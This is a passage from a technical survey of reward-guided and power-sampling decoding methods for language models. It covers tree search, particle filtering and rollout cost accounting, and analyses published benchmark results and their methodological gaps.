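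The proof assumes that both scorers make errors that average zero, have the same variance and don't depend on the text. Both methods then give the right value on average, and the variance of the one-line version is never higher. This follows from Li's identity, because a one-line rollout includes only σ²(s), the variance due to the next step, and not the variance from later steps. In the Background's example, using one-line rollouts cuts the sampling variance from 0.218 to 0.034, or by about 85%.

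The algebra is correct, but under the same assumptions, applying the value model directly to s, without sampling a line, would also remove the remaining 0.034. The proof therefore supports prefix scorers in general, and it depends on the scorer being as accurate on unfinished text as on finished text.

That is unlikely when a checker is available. A test suite gives the exact reward of a finished program, whereas a value model has to predict it. Suppose the value model is off by a fixed amount b. The average squared error is then b² + 0.034/N for one-line rollouts and 0.218/N for full ones. With eight rollouts, the one-line version is better if b is below 0.15. With 100 rollouts, b has to be below 0.04. (Zhoubian and colleagues assume that the true reward is unknown at decoding time, so both methods need a learned scorer.)

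The assumption that errors average zero is also doubtful. The value model's training data came from a tree search with full rollouts on 6,945 programming problems, with up to 30 iterations of five rollouts per problem, or up to about a million complete programs in total. The training label for each partial program was the average stored in the tree. As with Q(A) above, these averages depend on the search's choices, so they can be well above the base model's mean value. At decoding time, the search looks for the highest predictions, which favours prefixes whose value the model overestimates.

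The decoder itself doesn't save tokens by using one-line rollouts. At each iteration, it samples several continuations of the selected prefix, all the way to the end. The first line of each becomes a new branch, which the value model scores, and the complete programs become candidates for the final answer. With 100 candidates and the CodeQwen model, this took about 22,400 tokens per problem, against 25,600 for best-of-100. (The selection rule is UCT, an older relative of PUCT that leaves out the base probabilities. The branches are already samples from the model.)

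The table shows the average fraction of tests passed on APPS-500, a set of 500 programming problems. In the tree rows, the first number is iterations and the second is continuations per iteration.

| Policy | Decoder | Score | Seconds per problem |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-8B | Policy alone | 0.118 | – |
| Qwen3-8B | Best of 100, reward model | 0.214 | 16.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | Tree, 5 × 20 | 0.327 | 28.6 |
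| Qwen3-8B | Tree, 10 × 10 | 0.355 | 36.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | Tree, 20 × 5 | 0.415 | 41.5 |
| Qwen3-8B after further training | Policy alone | 0.565 | – |
| Qwen3-8B after further training | Best of 260, value model | 0.619 | about 41.5 |
| Qwen3-8B after further training | Tree, 20 × 5 | 0.642 | 41.5 |

The first three tree rows use the same policy and value model, with 100 programs each. They differ in how often the search can change direction, and the score rises from 0.327 to 0.415 as the number of iterations increases from five to 20. This is good evidence that moving effort to promising branches helps, though it takes 45% more time.

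In the last three rows, which compare the methods at equal time, the tree search gains 7.7 points over the policy alone. Using the value model only to choose among 260 finished programs gains 5.4 points, so the search adds the other 2.3. The result comes from one training run and 500 problems, so some of that gap could be chance.

Zhoubian and colleagues also used the tree with a reward model trained on the same problems with the same test-based reward. With this model, they scored 0.221 with the tree and 0.214 without it. Like the PPO-MCTS result, this suggests that a tree adds little unless its scorer can handle unfinished text. This doesn't test one-line against full rollouts, because the scorer changed both in the tree and in the final selection.

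### TreeBoN: pruning a tree of segments

Qiu, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *TreeBoN*, use a simpler tree, with no visit counts and no backup. With their usual settings, it works as follows:

1. Sample 128 openings, each a quarter of the maximum response length.
2. Score the openings and keep the best 32.
3. Sample four continuations of each, again a quarter of the maximum length, which brings the number back to 128.
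4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the responses reach full length, then return the one that a reward model scores highest.

This generates as many tokens as best-of-128. The difference is that the tree stops spending tokens on weak openings.

The partial score compares a model trained with DPO to the model it started from. If the DPO model matched the tilted target exactly, each token's probability ratio would be W(sa)/W(s), as in emulated fine-tuning. Summing the logarithms of these ratios over the tokens written so far would give log W(s) − log W(prompt), so the sum would rank prefixes by their exponential value without any rollouts. Qiu and colleagues divide each token's term by its position, which gives the opening more weight and breaks this exact relationship. The weighting made no clear difference. The win rate was 62.1% with it and 61.5% with the plain sum, and the standard error was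 almost three points.

GPT-4 judged the responses against those of best-of-128 on 100 prompts from each of several datasets, with three random seeds. TreeBoN won about 60% to 65% of the comparisons. With only eight openings, and so about 6% of the computation, it still won 55%. When Qiu and colleagues replaced the DPO score with an ordinary reward model and kept the same tree, the advantage over best-of-128 almost disappeared. (Reward scores on their partial responses were a poor guide to the final reward.)

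They also compared TreeBoN with two decoders that use partial rewards to drop weak text early, at roughly equal token counts. Against best-of-16, the win rates were:

| Decoder | Up to 192 tokens | Up to 384 tokens |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Speculative rejection | 49.7% | 48.8% |
| CARDS | 51.0% | 49.7% |
| TreeBoN | 63.2% | 55.2% |

Qiu and colleagues match the two methods' computation well, but not completely. They count one scoring model for each method, the reward model for best-of-N and the DPO model for TreeBoN. But TreeBoN also runs the reward model on its finished responses, which could increase its total computation by as much as 50%.

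On GSM8K, TreeBoN used a scorer trained to judge individual reasoning steps. With a limit of 192 tokens and 128 samples, it solved 51.0% of the problems, compared with 43.7% for best-of-N. With a limit of 384 tokens, best-of-N was slightly ahead, at 97.3% against 95.7%. The tree helped only when the limit was too short for many solutions to finish. There was little room for improvement at 384 tokens, so these results don't show whether the tree would help on problems that are hard for other reasons.

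### W2S-AlignTree: guidance from a small model

In *TreeBoN*, the scoring model is about as large as the model that writes the text. *W2S-AlignTree* (Ding, Wang and colleagues, 2025) computes the same kind of score with two much smaller models. Its sentiment and summarization experiments use two 124-million-parameter versions of GPT-2, one with DPO training and one without, to guide models of up to 8 billion parameters. The score of a prefix is the difference between its log-probabilities under the two small models. This score therefore approximates the exponential value under the small model's target, and it works for the large model only if the small and large models would rank prefixes similarly.

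The search uses a version of PUCT that explores more when the large model's next-token probabilities are more spread out. Like the cooperative decoder of 2021, it stores the highest value below each prefix. At the end, it collects the finished responses from the most promising branches and returns the one the small models score highest.

Separate reward models judged the results. These are the scores for Llama 3 8B:

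| Decoder | Sentiment | Summaries |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Base model | 2.25 | 1.57 |
| Best of 16 | 3.98 | 1.43 |
| Beam search over chunks | 4.53 | 1.89 |
| W2S-AlignTree | 4.78 | 2.19 |

The sentiment score is a classifier's log-odds that a text is positive. Scores of 4.53 and 4.78 correspond to probabilities of 98.9% and 99.2%, so the two best methods are nearly equal in practice. For summaries, Ding and colleagues report a relative gain of 15.9% over chunk-level beam search. Like Transfer Q's reward ratio, this percentage depends on the reward model's zero point.

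On a third task, general instruction following, a pair of 1-billion-parameter models guided eight larger models. W2S-AlignTree scored highest with six of the eight under each of two reward models. Chunk-level beam search scored highest with the other two, both of which already had instruction training.

The methods in these comparisons didn't have matched budgets. Best-of-N used 16 samples, the beam search kept four candidates with four continuations each, and Ding and colleagues tuned each method for quality. For sentiment, they report the best result among three values of c.

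The backup rule mattered more than the new selection rule. On sentiment with Llama 3 8B, removing the adjustment for uncertainty lowered the score from 4.80 to 4.57, while storing the average of the branches instead of the maximum lowered it to 3.29. A basic tree search with averages scored 3.30, which is worse than best-of-16.

### What a test of rollouts would need

A direct test of rollouts would keep the policy, the selection rule and the final judge fixed, and change only how the search scores a new prefix. None of the comparisons above does this. Several change the scorer within a fixed tree, but they only replace one trained model with another.

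Their results may also not carry over to trees with rollouts. Maximum backup did well with scorers that have no sampling noise. A tree that uses single rollouts with a checker needs to average the scores, and Ding and colleagues' basic search did poorly with averages. Whether it would do as poorly with rollouts is unknown, because averaging can be the best way to handle noisy scores even if it blurs precise ones.

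The budget would also need to be chosen carefully, because with 50 iterations each, the tree with rollouts uses far more computation. If each tree can instead generate 10,000 tokens, with 200 tokens left to write, the rollout tree can evaluate about 50 prefixes, while a tree that adds one token at a time and scores each prefix directly can evaluate up to 10,000.

On the other hand, each rollout also produces a finished response. If the decoder can run the checker, it can return the first rollout that passes and stop searching. Tree search that uses rollouts and a checker should therefore also have to beat best-of-N sampling, which needs no tree, with the same number of tokens.

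## Experiments: particle methods and power sampling

Sequential Monte Carlo, like tree search, compares several unfinished responses, called particles, but it keeps a fixed number of them and extends them all together. It regularly copies the promising ones and drops the others.

### How sequential Monte Carlo works

All particles start at the prompt with equal weights. The method then repeats three steps until the responses are complete:

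1. Extend. Sample the next token, or the next block of tokens, for each particle.
2. Weight. Multiply each particle's weight by a factor that reflects how promising the new text is.
3. Resample. Draw a new set of particles from the old set, with replacement and with probability proportional to weight, then make the weights equal again.

In step 3, a heavy particle usually gets several copies and a light one usually disappears. The copies start out identical but diverge because the model continues each one separately.

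Resampling reduces variety, so most versions skip it until the weights become uneven. The usual measure is the effective sample size,

ESS = 1 / Σ wᵢ²,

where the weights wᵢ sum to one. Four particles with equal weights have an ESS of 4. If the weights are 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, the ESS is 1.9, so the four particles are worth about two. A typical rule is to resample when the ESS falls below half the number of particles.

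The ideal factor for step 2 follows from the Background's formula q(s) = p(s) · W(s)/Z. The base model already reaches s with probability p(s), so a particle's total weight should be proportional to W(s), and extending s to a longer prefix s′ should multiply it by

W(s′) / W(s).

In *On the Power of (Approximate) Reward Models for Inference-Time Scaling*, Zhu and Lu (2026) use the same ratio with approximate values and prove that the computation grows only polynomially with length if the values are accurate enough.

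In the Background's example with β = 0.5, W is 3.04 before the first token, 2.28 after A and 4.83 after B. A particle's weight is therefore multiplied by 0.75 if it chose A and by 1.59 if it chose B. If seven of ten particles chose A and three chose B, the total weights are 5.2 for A and 4.8 for B, so resampling gives B a share of 0.48, as the exact next-token rule requires.

When we multiply these ratios along a whole response, the intermediate values cancel and leave exp(r(y)/β)/Z. Estimated values cancel too, so bad estimates don't change a finished response's total weight. They do harm by removing good prefixes before they can finish. Without intermediate values, every factor is 1 until the end, so the method amounts to sampling complete responses and drawing one with probability proportional to exp(r/β), a softer version of best-of-N sampling.

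### Prefix-only and lookahead weights

Markovic-Voronov and colleagues combine a sharpened base model with reward factors that can apply to unfinished text. They consider two weights for a prefix: a prefix-only weight, which uses the reward factors so far, and a lookahead weight, which also includes the average product of all future factors, estimated from rollouts. If the base model is unsharpened and the only reward factor is exp(r/β) at the end, this lookahead term is W(s).

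They prove that the exact lookahead weight predicts the final weight with the smallest mean squared error possible from the prefix alone. Leaving out the lookahead term adds an error that depends on how far the term is from 1. Estimating the term from N rollouts instead adds an error that shrinks as 1/N, so a noisy estimate can be worse than none. This comparison isn't a reliable guide to resampling, though, because resampling depends only on the ratios between particle weights. Multiplying every final reward factor by 1,000 would make the prefix-only error very large but leave resampling unchanged.

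Their decoder doesn't use rollouts to weight particles. It uses them only to repair weak copies:

1. Extend each of 16 particles by one block, sampling at a temperature of 0.25. This raises each next-token probability to the fourth power and rescales the results to sum to one.
2. Weight the particles by their reward factors, without lookahead.
3. If the ESS is too low, resample.
4. Find the duplicated particles whose reward is below a threshold, and sample a replacement for the last block of each.
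5. Run two rollouts from the old version and two from the new one. Use them to estimate both lookahead terms and decide whether to accept the replacement.

Steps 4 and 5 run twice for each weak duplicate, which takes eight rollouts. Step 5 uses Metropolis–Hastings, a standard way to sample from a distribution by proposing changes. It accepts a change with probability min(1, ratio), where the ratio compares the target probabilities of the new and old versions and corrects for how likely each was to be proposed from the other.

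In practice, the full decoding procedure is a reward-guided search with some random choices, and it doesn't sample exactly from either of the paper's targets. Steps 1 to 3 use a target that sharpens each token's probabilities, whereas step 5 uses one that sharpens the probability of the whole sequence. Step 5 also breaks a condition of Metropolis–Hastings, which preserves its target only if moves in both directions are possible. The step can move a particle out of the low-reward group but not back into it, because particles above the threshold never enter the step.

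### Results with an outside reward

Markovic-Voronov and colleagues tested three models on MATH500 (500 competition mathematics problems), HumanEval (164 Python tasks) and GPQA (difficult multiple-choice science questions). For mathematics and science, they used blocks of 512 tokens and process reward models, which are trained to score the steps of an unfinished solution. For code, they used blocks of 64 tokens and a reward based on unit tests, plus a smaller one for valid syntax. Their list of settings doesn't include the rollout length.

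The table shows the percentage of problems solved by the full decoder and by a version that has the same rewards and number of particles but skips steps 4 and 5.

| Model | Decoder | MATH500 | HumanEval | GPQA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Without corrections | 71.0 | 78.7 | 32.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Full decoder | 79.0 | 87.8 | 38.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Without corrections | 75.6 | 75.0 | 38.4 |
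| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Full decoder | 78.2 | 85.4 | 42.4 |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B | Without corrections | 51.6 | 62.8 | 38.8 |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B | Full decoder | 60.4 | 78.1 | 42.4 |

(For Qwen2.5-7B on MATH500, the abstract gives 78.4% instead of 79.0%.)

All nine scores rise, by 7.5 points on average. The paper credits lookahead with the improvement, but the comparison removes the lookahead and the correction step together. Giving weak duplicates two more tries at their last block could help even if the decoder judged the new block by its immediate reward. The appendix gives the acceptance formula for that version, but the paper reports no results for it.

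A more serious problem with the HumanEval scores is that the paper doesn't say whether the decoder's reward uses the same unit tests that HumanEval uses to grade programs. If it does, the decoder can check its programs against the grading tests, and its score of 87.8% isn't comparable with that of a method that can't.

This also affects the comparison with best-of-N sampling, which scores 60.9% on HumanEval with Qwen2.5-7B. That baseline ranks 32 responses by likelihood under the base model, without running any tests. A fair baseline would sample programs, run the same tests on each and return one that passes. The base model solves 32.9% of the tasks on a single try, so the share of tasks for which at least one of 16 programs passes could be much higher than 60.9%.

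A further experiment on 82 of the HumanEval tasks varied the number of particles or samples from 2 to 128 and plotted accuracy against total tokens. Best-of-N sampling levelled off at 73%, while the full decoder reached 94% at about 144,000 tokens per problem. Comparing by tokens accounts for computation, but best-of-N again ranked its responses by likelihood. The particle method without corrections is the better comparison because it used the same reward as the full decoder, and it also levelled off at 73%. This may be because repeated resampling left it with many copies of the same few programs, which fresh blocks in the correction step would help to fix.

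### Power sampling and the PLAN/GUESS example

Ji and colleagues use no outside reward and aim at the power target from the Background, p(y)^α. In their experiments α is 4, which corresponds to β = 1/3. For this target, the next-token rule becomes

q(a | s) ∝ p(a | s)^α · ζ(a),

where ζ(a) is the average of (likelihood of the continuation)^(α − 1) over base-model continuations of sa. The first factor alone gives ordinary low-temperature sampling. The second adds the lookahead.

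Their example is a model that has to compute 2 + 2. It begins with PLAN with probability 0.4 or GUESS with probability 0.6. After PLAN it always writes CALC, and then answers correctly 95% of the time. After GUESS it answers correctly 55% of the time. There are four possible responses:

| Response | Base probability | Share under p⁴ |
| --- | --- | --- |
| PLAN, CALC, correct | 0.38 | 0.55 |
| PLAN, CALC, wrong | 0.02 | below 0.001 |
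| GUESS, correct | 0.33 | 0.31 |
| GUESS, wrong | 0.27 | 0.14 |

Low-temperature sampling chooses the first token using only the first-token probabilities, so it picks PLAN with probability 0.4⁴/(0.4⁴ + 0.6⁴) = 0.165, compared with 0.4 under the base model. The power target also multiplies each first token's weight by ζ, which is 0.95⁴ + 0.05⁴ = 0.815 after PLAN and 0.55⁴ + 0.45⁴ = 0.133 after GUESS. The resulting weights are 0.0209 and 0.0172, so PLAN gets probability 0.55. Overall accuracy is 71% under the base model, 74% with low-temperature sampling and 86% under the power target.

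PLAN gains probability under the power target because its continuations are predictable, and in this example the predictable answer happens to be right. If PLAN instead led to the wrong answer 95% of the time, it would still have probability 0.55, but accuracy would fall from 35% under the base model to 31% under the power target.

*Adaptive Power Sampling for LLM Reasoning* (2026) measures this with a gap δ, the average log-likelihood of correct responses minus that of incorrect ones, with both averages taken under the power target. The derivative of the target's accuracy A with respect to α is A(1 − A) · δ, so raising α improves accuracy as long as δ is positive.

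Arzhantsev, Sakhi and Chopin (2026), in *Self-Consistency via Marginal Sharpening*, argue for sharpening the probability of the final answer, summed over all the ways of reaching it, instead of the probability of each full response. In the example, the correct answer has total probability 0.71. Raising 0.71 and 0.29 to the fourth power and normalising gives 97% accuracy, compared with 86% for power sampling.

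### The decoder with blocks

Choosing every token with rollouts would take too long, so the experiments of Ji and colleagues use blocks of 192 tokens:

1. Sample several possible next blocks from the base model and keep the eight most likely (K = 8).
2. Run eight rollouts from each block (N = 8), stopping after 192 tokens.
3. Estimate ζ for each block, and compute the blocks' probabilities with the jackknife correction.
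4. Draw one block, append it and repeat.

This sharpens the blocks slightly more than the target requires. The formula p^α · ζ is meant for a list of all possible blocks, but step 1 draws the candidates from the base model, which already favours likely blocks. Weighting them by p^α then raises a block's own probability to roughly the fifth power instead of the fourth. Keeping only the eight most likely candidates sharpens the distribution further.

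The results for the two Qwen models were:

| Decoder | MATH500, Qwen2.5-7B | HumanEval, Qwen2.5-7B | MATH500, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | HumanEval, Qwen2.5-Math-7B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Base model | 49.8 | 32.9 | 49.6 | 32.9 |
| Low temperature | 62.8 | 52.4 | 69.0 | 51.2 |
| Best of 32 by likelihood | 65.0 | 60.9 | 68.4 | 51.2 |
| Majority vote of 16 | 67.0 | 74.2 | 78.9 | 59.1 |
| Markov chain power sampling | 70.6 | 62.2 | 74.8 | 57.3 |
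| Power sampling with rollouts | 70.8 | 75.6 | 75.8 | 60.4 |
| GRPO training on mathematics | 74.0 | 56.1 | 78.5 | 53.7 |

With Qwen2.5-7B, the rollout decoder raises MATH500 from 49.8% to 70.8% and HumanEval from 32.9% to 75.6%. Low temperature alone accounts for 13 of the 21 points on MATH500 and about 20 of the 43 on HumanEval. Majority voting beats power sampling on MATH500 with Qwen2.5-Math-7B. GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, does better on MATH500 with both models but worse on HumanEval, where its mathematical training is less relevant.

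The Markov chain method of Karan and Du (2025) targets the same power distribution without estimating ζ. It repeatedly rewrites part of a response and uses a Metropolis–Hastings step to accept or reject each change. On MATH500 with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, it took 2.5 minutes per prompt, compared with 0.22 minutes for the rollout decoder. The difference was smallest on GPQA with DeepSeek-Math-7B, where it took 0.63 minutes and the rollout decoder took 0.25.

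The rollout decoder took only about 2.5 to 3.5 times as long as ordinary decoding, although it generates 64 rollout tokens for every token it keeps. A GPU can run the rollouts in parallel, so elapsed time understates the computation.

The method also improved a larger model, Qwen2.5-32B, raising its MATH500 score from 57.7% to 74.8% and its HumanEval score from 39.2% to 79.3%. Gains were much smaller for a DeepSeek model already trained with GRPO, whose MATH500 score rose by only one point, to 50.2%.

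### Which settings matter?

Changing K and N together between 4 and 16 had little effect. The power α mattered more, and results were usually best at 4 or 5 and often worse at 8. In *Explore Broadly, Reason Sharply*, Theodoropoulos, Jiang and colleagues (2026) warn that a sampler with a high power can get stuck in plausible but incorrect reasoning. They run several samplers at different powers and let them exchange responses.

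Ji and colleagues also varied rollout length and block length one at a time on MATH500 with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, keeping the other at 192 tokens.

| Length in tokens | Accuracy, rollouts varied | Minutes per prompt | Accuracy, blocks varied | Minutes per prompt |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 48 | 74.8 | 0.09 | 76.4 | 0.43 |
| 96 | 75.6 | 0.16 | 74.8 | 0.26 |
| 192 | 75.8 | 0.22 | 75.8 | 0.22 |
| 384 | 76.2 | 0.29 | 74.8 | 0.14 |
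| 768 | 74.8 | 0.38 | 70.4 | 0.11 |

The standard error of each accuracy is about two points, so the table shows no clear effect of rollout length. A 48-token rollout did about as well as one of 768 tokens, which is longer than the average response. Accuracy drops most clearly at a block size of 768, where most responses fit in a single block, so the decoder rarely selects between continuations of a partial response. Accuracy at that size is 70.4%, close to the 69.0% of low-temperature sampling.

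### Does the decoder sample from the power target?

*A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test-Time Sharpening LLMs* (Talwar, Nemeth and Moss, 2026) argues that the decoder is in effect searching for likely text, which doesn't require an accurate estimate of ζ. The estimate is an average involving the likelihoods of long continuations raised to the power α − 1. If the log-likelihoods of two rollouts differ by 10, their terms at α = 4 differ by a factor of e³⁰, or about 10¹³. The largest term then determines almost all of the average, so the decoder picks the block with the most likely single rollout, after allowing for the block's own likelihood.

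They did not run this decoder, but they tested Power-SMC, a particle method by Azizi and colleagues (2026) that has the same target and uses prefix-only weights. With 64 particles and α = 4, the effective sample size (ESS) fell to about 8 within 64 tokens of each resampling. By the end, the particles shared only six distinct prefixes.

As a simple alternative, Talwar and colleagues sampled 16 responses at low temperature and, every 64 tokens, kept and copied the four most likely. On MATH500, this scored within one point of Power-SMC with all three of their models (e.g. 70.0% against 70.6% with Qwen2.5-7B). On GPQA, it scored 1.5 to 3.2 points lower than Power-SMC, so simple selection doesn't fully explain Power-SMC's results.

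They also trained models to match the power target directly. One model gained on both benchmarks, reaching 78.4% on MATH500 and 41.0% on GPQA. Another gained less on MATH500 than it did from Power-SMC. Qwen2.5-7B collapsed into very short responses, because every extra token lowers a response's likelihood and the power target magnifies the difference. The rollout decoder of Ji and colleagues did not shorten responses in this way. With Qwen2.5-Math-7B, its MATH500 responses averaged 667 tokens, against 640 for ordinary decoding. Although the models differ, this is some evidence that the decoder stays far from the exact power target.

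The average loss of 4.29 points without the jackknife is harder to explain this way. If one rollout dominates, its block gets probability 1 without the correction, and the jackknife can't change the choice. With eight rollouts, another block may get probability 1 when the dominant rollout is left out. The corrected values are then 8 × 1 − 7 × 7/8 = 1.875 for the first block and −0.875 for the second, so the first is still chosen. Negative values should also be common under this account, but Ji and colleagues saw none. Either the rollout likelihoods vary much less in their experiments than Talwar and colleagues assume, or the 4.29 points have some other cause. Measuring the spread of the likelihoods inside the decoder would show which.

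### Why do so few rollouts help?

By Hoeffding's inequality, about 1,200 rollouts per candidate are enough to estimate ten mean values to within 0.05. Exponentiated rewards can require far more. If log-likelihoods are normally distributed with a standard deviation of only 2, the relative variance at β = 1/3 is e³⁶ − 1, or about 4 × 10¹⁵. Yet these decoders improve with two or eight rollouts.

*The Model Knows, the Decoder Finds* (Nguyen, Zimmer and colleagues, 2026) provides the cleanest test of what the rollouts contribute. Its particle method also aims at the power target. One version resamples by likelihood alone, and another differs only in adding an estimate of ζ from two short rollouts at some of the resampling points. The table gives each decoder's average over nine scores, from the same three models and three benchmarks as above.

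| Decoder | Outside reward | Rollouts per estimate | Average accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Base model | No | 0 | 36.9 |
| Low temperature | No | 0 | 47.0 |
| Majority vote of 16 | No | 0 | 52.5 |
| Block power sampling, no jackknife | No | 8 | 50.1 |
| Block power sampling, jackknife | No | 8 | 54.4 |
| Power particles, likelihood only | No | 0 | 51.4 |
| Power particles with rollouts | No | 2 | 53.9 |
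| Reward particles, no corrections | Yes | 0 | 58.2 |
| Reward particles with corrections | Yes | 2 | 65.8 |

The power particles gain 14.6 points over the base model without any rollouts, and the rollouts add 2.4. Nearly half of those 2.4 points come from one result, on GPQA with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, where accuracy rose from 32.3% to 42.9%. The scores also come from each version's best run, so the true effect could be smaller. A small network that Nguyen and colleagues trained to imitate the rollouts produced the same average gain.

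One reason a few rollouts seem to be enough is that they contribute only a small part of the result. There are three further explanations for why a few are enough for that part.

The first possible explanation is that the base models solve many of the problems on a single try. They solve about a third to a half of MATH500 and HumanEval this way, so even two rollouts will often include a good one. This could matter for the reward-guided decoder, but no experiment varies the success rate while keeping the rest fixed. The gains also don't closely follow the pass rates. On MATH500, the two Qwen base models have almost the same pass rate, but corrections add 8.0 points for one and 2.6 for the other. The explanation doesn't apply directly to power sampling, because every rollout returns a likelihood whether or not its answer is correct.

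Another possibility is that stopping rollouts early makes them less noisy, since each one contains fewer random choices. The experiment on rollout length supports only part of this. Short rollouts did no measurable harm and took less time, but the longest rollouts did not do clearly worse than the shortest, which they should have if noise were the main problem.

The best-supported explanation is that a decoder can choose well without accurate value estimates. It only has to avoid the worse blocks more often than chance, and it chooses again at the next block. This fits the findings that K and N have little effect, that very large blocks hurt performance, and that simple likelihood selection works well on MATH500. The jackknife result is the main evidence against this explanation, because the correction is meant to make the probabilities more accurate.

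Even good estimates can't help if the decoder has no choices left to make. On GPQA, DeepSeek-Math-7B's median answer was only 27 characters long, and adding rollouts to the power particles lowered its score from 33.3% to 32.3%, a difference of two questions.

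## Cost: counting tokens, and spending fewer rollouts

A decoder that runs rollouts at every token throws away almost everything it generates. Suppose it has just appended a candidate token at position t of a response with T tokens. Each rollout then writes the remaining T − t tokens, and the decoder needs K · N such rollouts. Adding this up over all positions gives

K · N · [ (T − 1) + (T − 2) + … + 0 ] = K · N · T(T − 1)/2.

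With T = 512, K = 10 and N = 8, the total is 10,465,280 tokens, 20,440 times as many as one plain response. Doubling T roughly quadruples the total.

Choosing text one block at a time takes far fewer tokens. If the decoder divides the response into m equal blocks and writes K candidates for each, the candidates take K · T tokens over the whole response. The rollouts add K · N · T(m − 1)/2 tokens. The last decision needs no rollouts because its candidates complete the response. With eight blocks of 64 tokens, the total is 5,120 + 143,360 = 148,480 tokens, or 290 plain responses. Stopping each rollout after 64 tokens lowers the total to 40,960, or 80 plain responses.

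Short rollouts save more tokens as responses get longer. For a response of 4,096 tokens in blocks of 64, full rollouts use about as many tokens as 2,530 plain responses, while short rollouts use only as many as 89.

Best-of-N sampling could spend the same tokens on complete responses. If a checker can recognise a correct answer, the decoder has to beat these chances of finding at least one:

| Rollout schedule | Tokens | Responses for the same tokens | Pass rate 1% | Pass rate 0.1% | Pass rate 0.01% |
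| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Every token | 10.5 million | 20,440 | 100% | 100% | 87% |
| Every 64 tokens | 148,000 | 290 | 95% | 25% | 3% |
| Every 64 tokens, rollouts of 64 tokens | 41,000 | 80 | 55% | 8% | 1% |

Rollouts at every token make sense only for problems that the base model almost never solves, and most rollouts would fail on those problems too. The block schedules can be worthwhile on a wider range of problems.

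As in tree search, full rollouts are also attempts at an answer. Because they share their beginnings, the schedule with 64-token blocks produces 570 attempts using about as many tokens as 290 separate ones. They are less useful than 570 independent attempts, though, since responses that share a bad beginning tend to fail together.

### Waiting time

Token counts overstate how long the user waits. *Beat the long tail* (2025), a paper on faster generation during training, models generation time as a fixed overhead plus some time for each pass through the model and some for each token processed. One pass can add a token to many texts at once, so running more rollouts side by side adds tokens without adding passes. However, each decision has to wait for the previous one.

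At position t, the decoder needs one pass to get the candidates and T − t passes to complete the rollouts. Doing this at every position of a 512-token response takes 131,328 successive passes, 257 times as many as plain decoding, whatever K and N are. Using 64-token blocks reduces the number to 2,304 (4.5 times plain decoding), and adding short rollouts lowers it to 960 (1.9 times). Best-of-N sampling needs 512 successive passes however many responses it draws, so it always needs fewer than the rollout methods do when both generate the same number of tokens.

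These ratios are lower limits on the waiting time, because a pass takes longer when it handles more texts. In *Guided Speculative Inference for Efficient Test-Time Alignment of LLMs* (2025), a small Qwen2.5 model on an H100 GPU took 0.20 seconds per reasoning step with one candidate and 0.32 seconds, or 1.6 times as long, with four. The power-sampling decoder of Ji and colleagues, which generates 64 rollout tokens for every token kept, took about three times as long as ordinary decoding.

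All K · N rollouts can also share the work of processing the prefix, because a language model can store its intermediate results for each token and reuse them. If each rollout processed the prefix again, the first schedule would require about 21 million tokens instead of 10.5 million. The continuations still need their own storage. In a model with the dimensions of Llama 7B at 16-bit precision, each token takes about half a megabyte, so 80 rollouts of 511 tokens take about 21 gigabytes.

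Even a count of arithmetic operations is a poor guide to running time. In *Every Rollout Counts*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) compared several ways of searching over reasoning steps with 256 parallel paths. Ordinary beam search used 6% fewer operations than a version that runs many separate beam searches, but it took 345 seconds, compared with 253 for the other version. They left out lookahead and Monte Carlo tree search because they considered sampling steps sequentially to be inefficient.

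### The cost of reward calls

The reward model has to read every text it scores. The next table assumes a reward model as large as the base model and leaves out the prompt. Its last column again gives the number of responses best-of-N could draw for the same total, which now includes the reward model reading each response once.

| Rollout schedule | Reward calls | Tokens read by the reward model | Best-of-N responses for the same total |
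| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Every token | 40,890 | 20.9 million | 30,700 |
| Every 64 tokens | 570 | 292,000 | 430 |
| Every 64 tokens, rollouts of 64 tokens | 570 | 184,000 | 220 |

Short rollouts save much less on this count. The base model writes only 64 new tokens per rollout, but the reward model reads the whole text up to that point, so it processes 4.5 times as many tokens as the base model generates. A reward model that stores its results for the prefix avoids the rereading, and best-of-N is then back to about 80 responses. (Reading is also faster than writing, since a model can read a whole text in one pass.)

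The size of the reward model matters just as much. Wang, Li and colleagues used a 7-billion-parameter reward model to guide a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, and the reward model accounted for about 87% of all operations in their beam search.

*A Critical Look At Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation* (2024) calculates the computation needed by a decoder that scores ten candidates per token without rollouts. Each token takes one pass through the language model and ten through the reward model. With DeBERTa-v3-large as the reward model, scoring adds 4.3 times the base model's own computation for GPT-2 Large, but only 0.47 times for Llama 2 7B, which is about 20 times larger than the reward model. Best-of-10 always adds nine times the base model's computation.

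The formula counts one new token per reward pass, which requires reusing stored results for the prefix. DeBERTa can't do this because it attends in both directions, so a new token changes its results for the whole text. If the text is 100 tokens long, the 0.47 becomes about 47.

### Published timings

Xu and colleagues timed Transfer Q, the decoder that completes a response for each of ten candidate tokens. They used a 7-billion-parameter base model and a reward model of the same size on a single RTX A6000 GPU, generating 128 tokens with each method.

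| Decoder | How it scores text | Seconds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GenARM | Trained scorer, one pass per token | 7.28 |
| ARGS | Reward model on ten unfinished texts per token | 7.74 |
| CARDS | Reward model on short segments, resampling the weak ones | 87.09 |
| Transfer Q | Reward model after a 20-token rollout for each of ten candidates | 130.53 |

Transfer Q needed about one second per token even with rollouts of only 20 tokens. By the counting above, it generated about 23,500 rollout tokens for a 128-token response, or 184 times the response's length. GenARM makes two passes per token through models of this size, so plain decoding would take about half as long as GenARM, or roughly 3.6 seconds. Transfer Q is about 36 times as slow as that. Because its ten rollouts run in parallel, the time grows only about a fifth as much as the token count. Rollouts to the end of the response would need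 3.3 times as many successive passes, or about seven minutes for 128 tokens if time grows in proportion.

Rashid, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Cost-Effective Reward Guided Text Generation*, counted model calls as well as minutes. Their own decoder, FaRMA, has a scorer that returns values for every possible next token in one pass. None of the decoders in their comparison runs rollouts while generating, but the results show how much timings depend on the set-up. These are for summaries of Reddit posts by a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, with average calls per summary:

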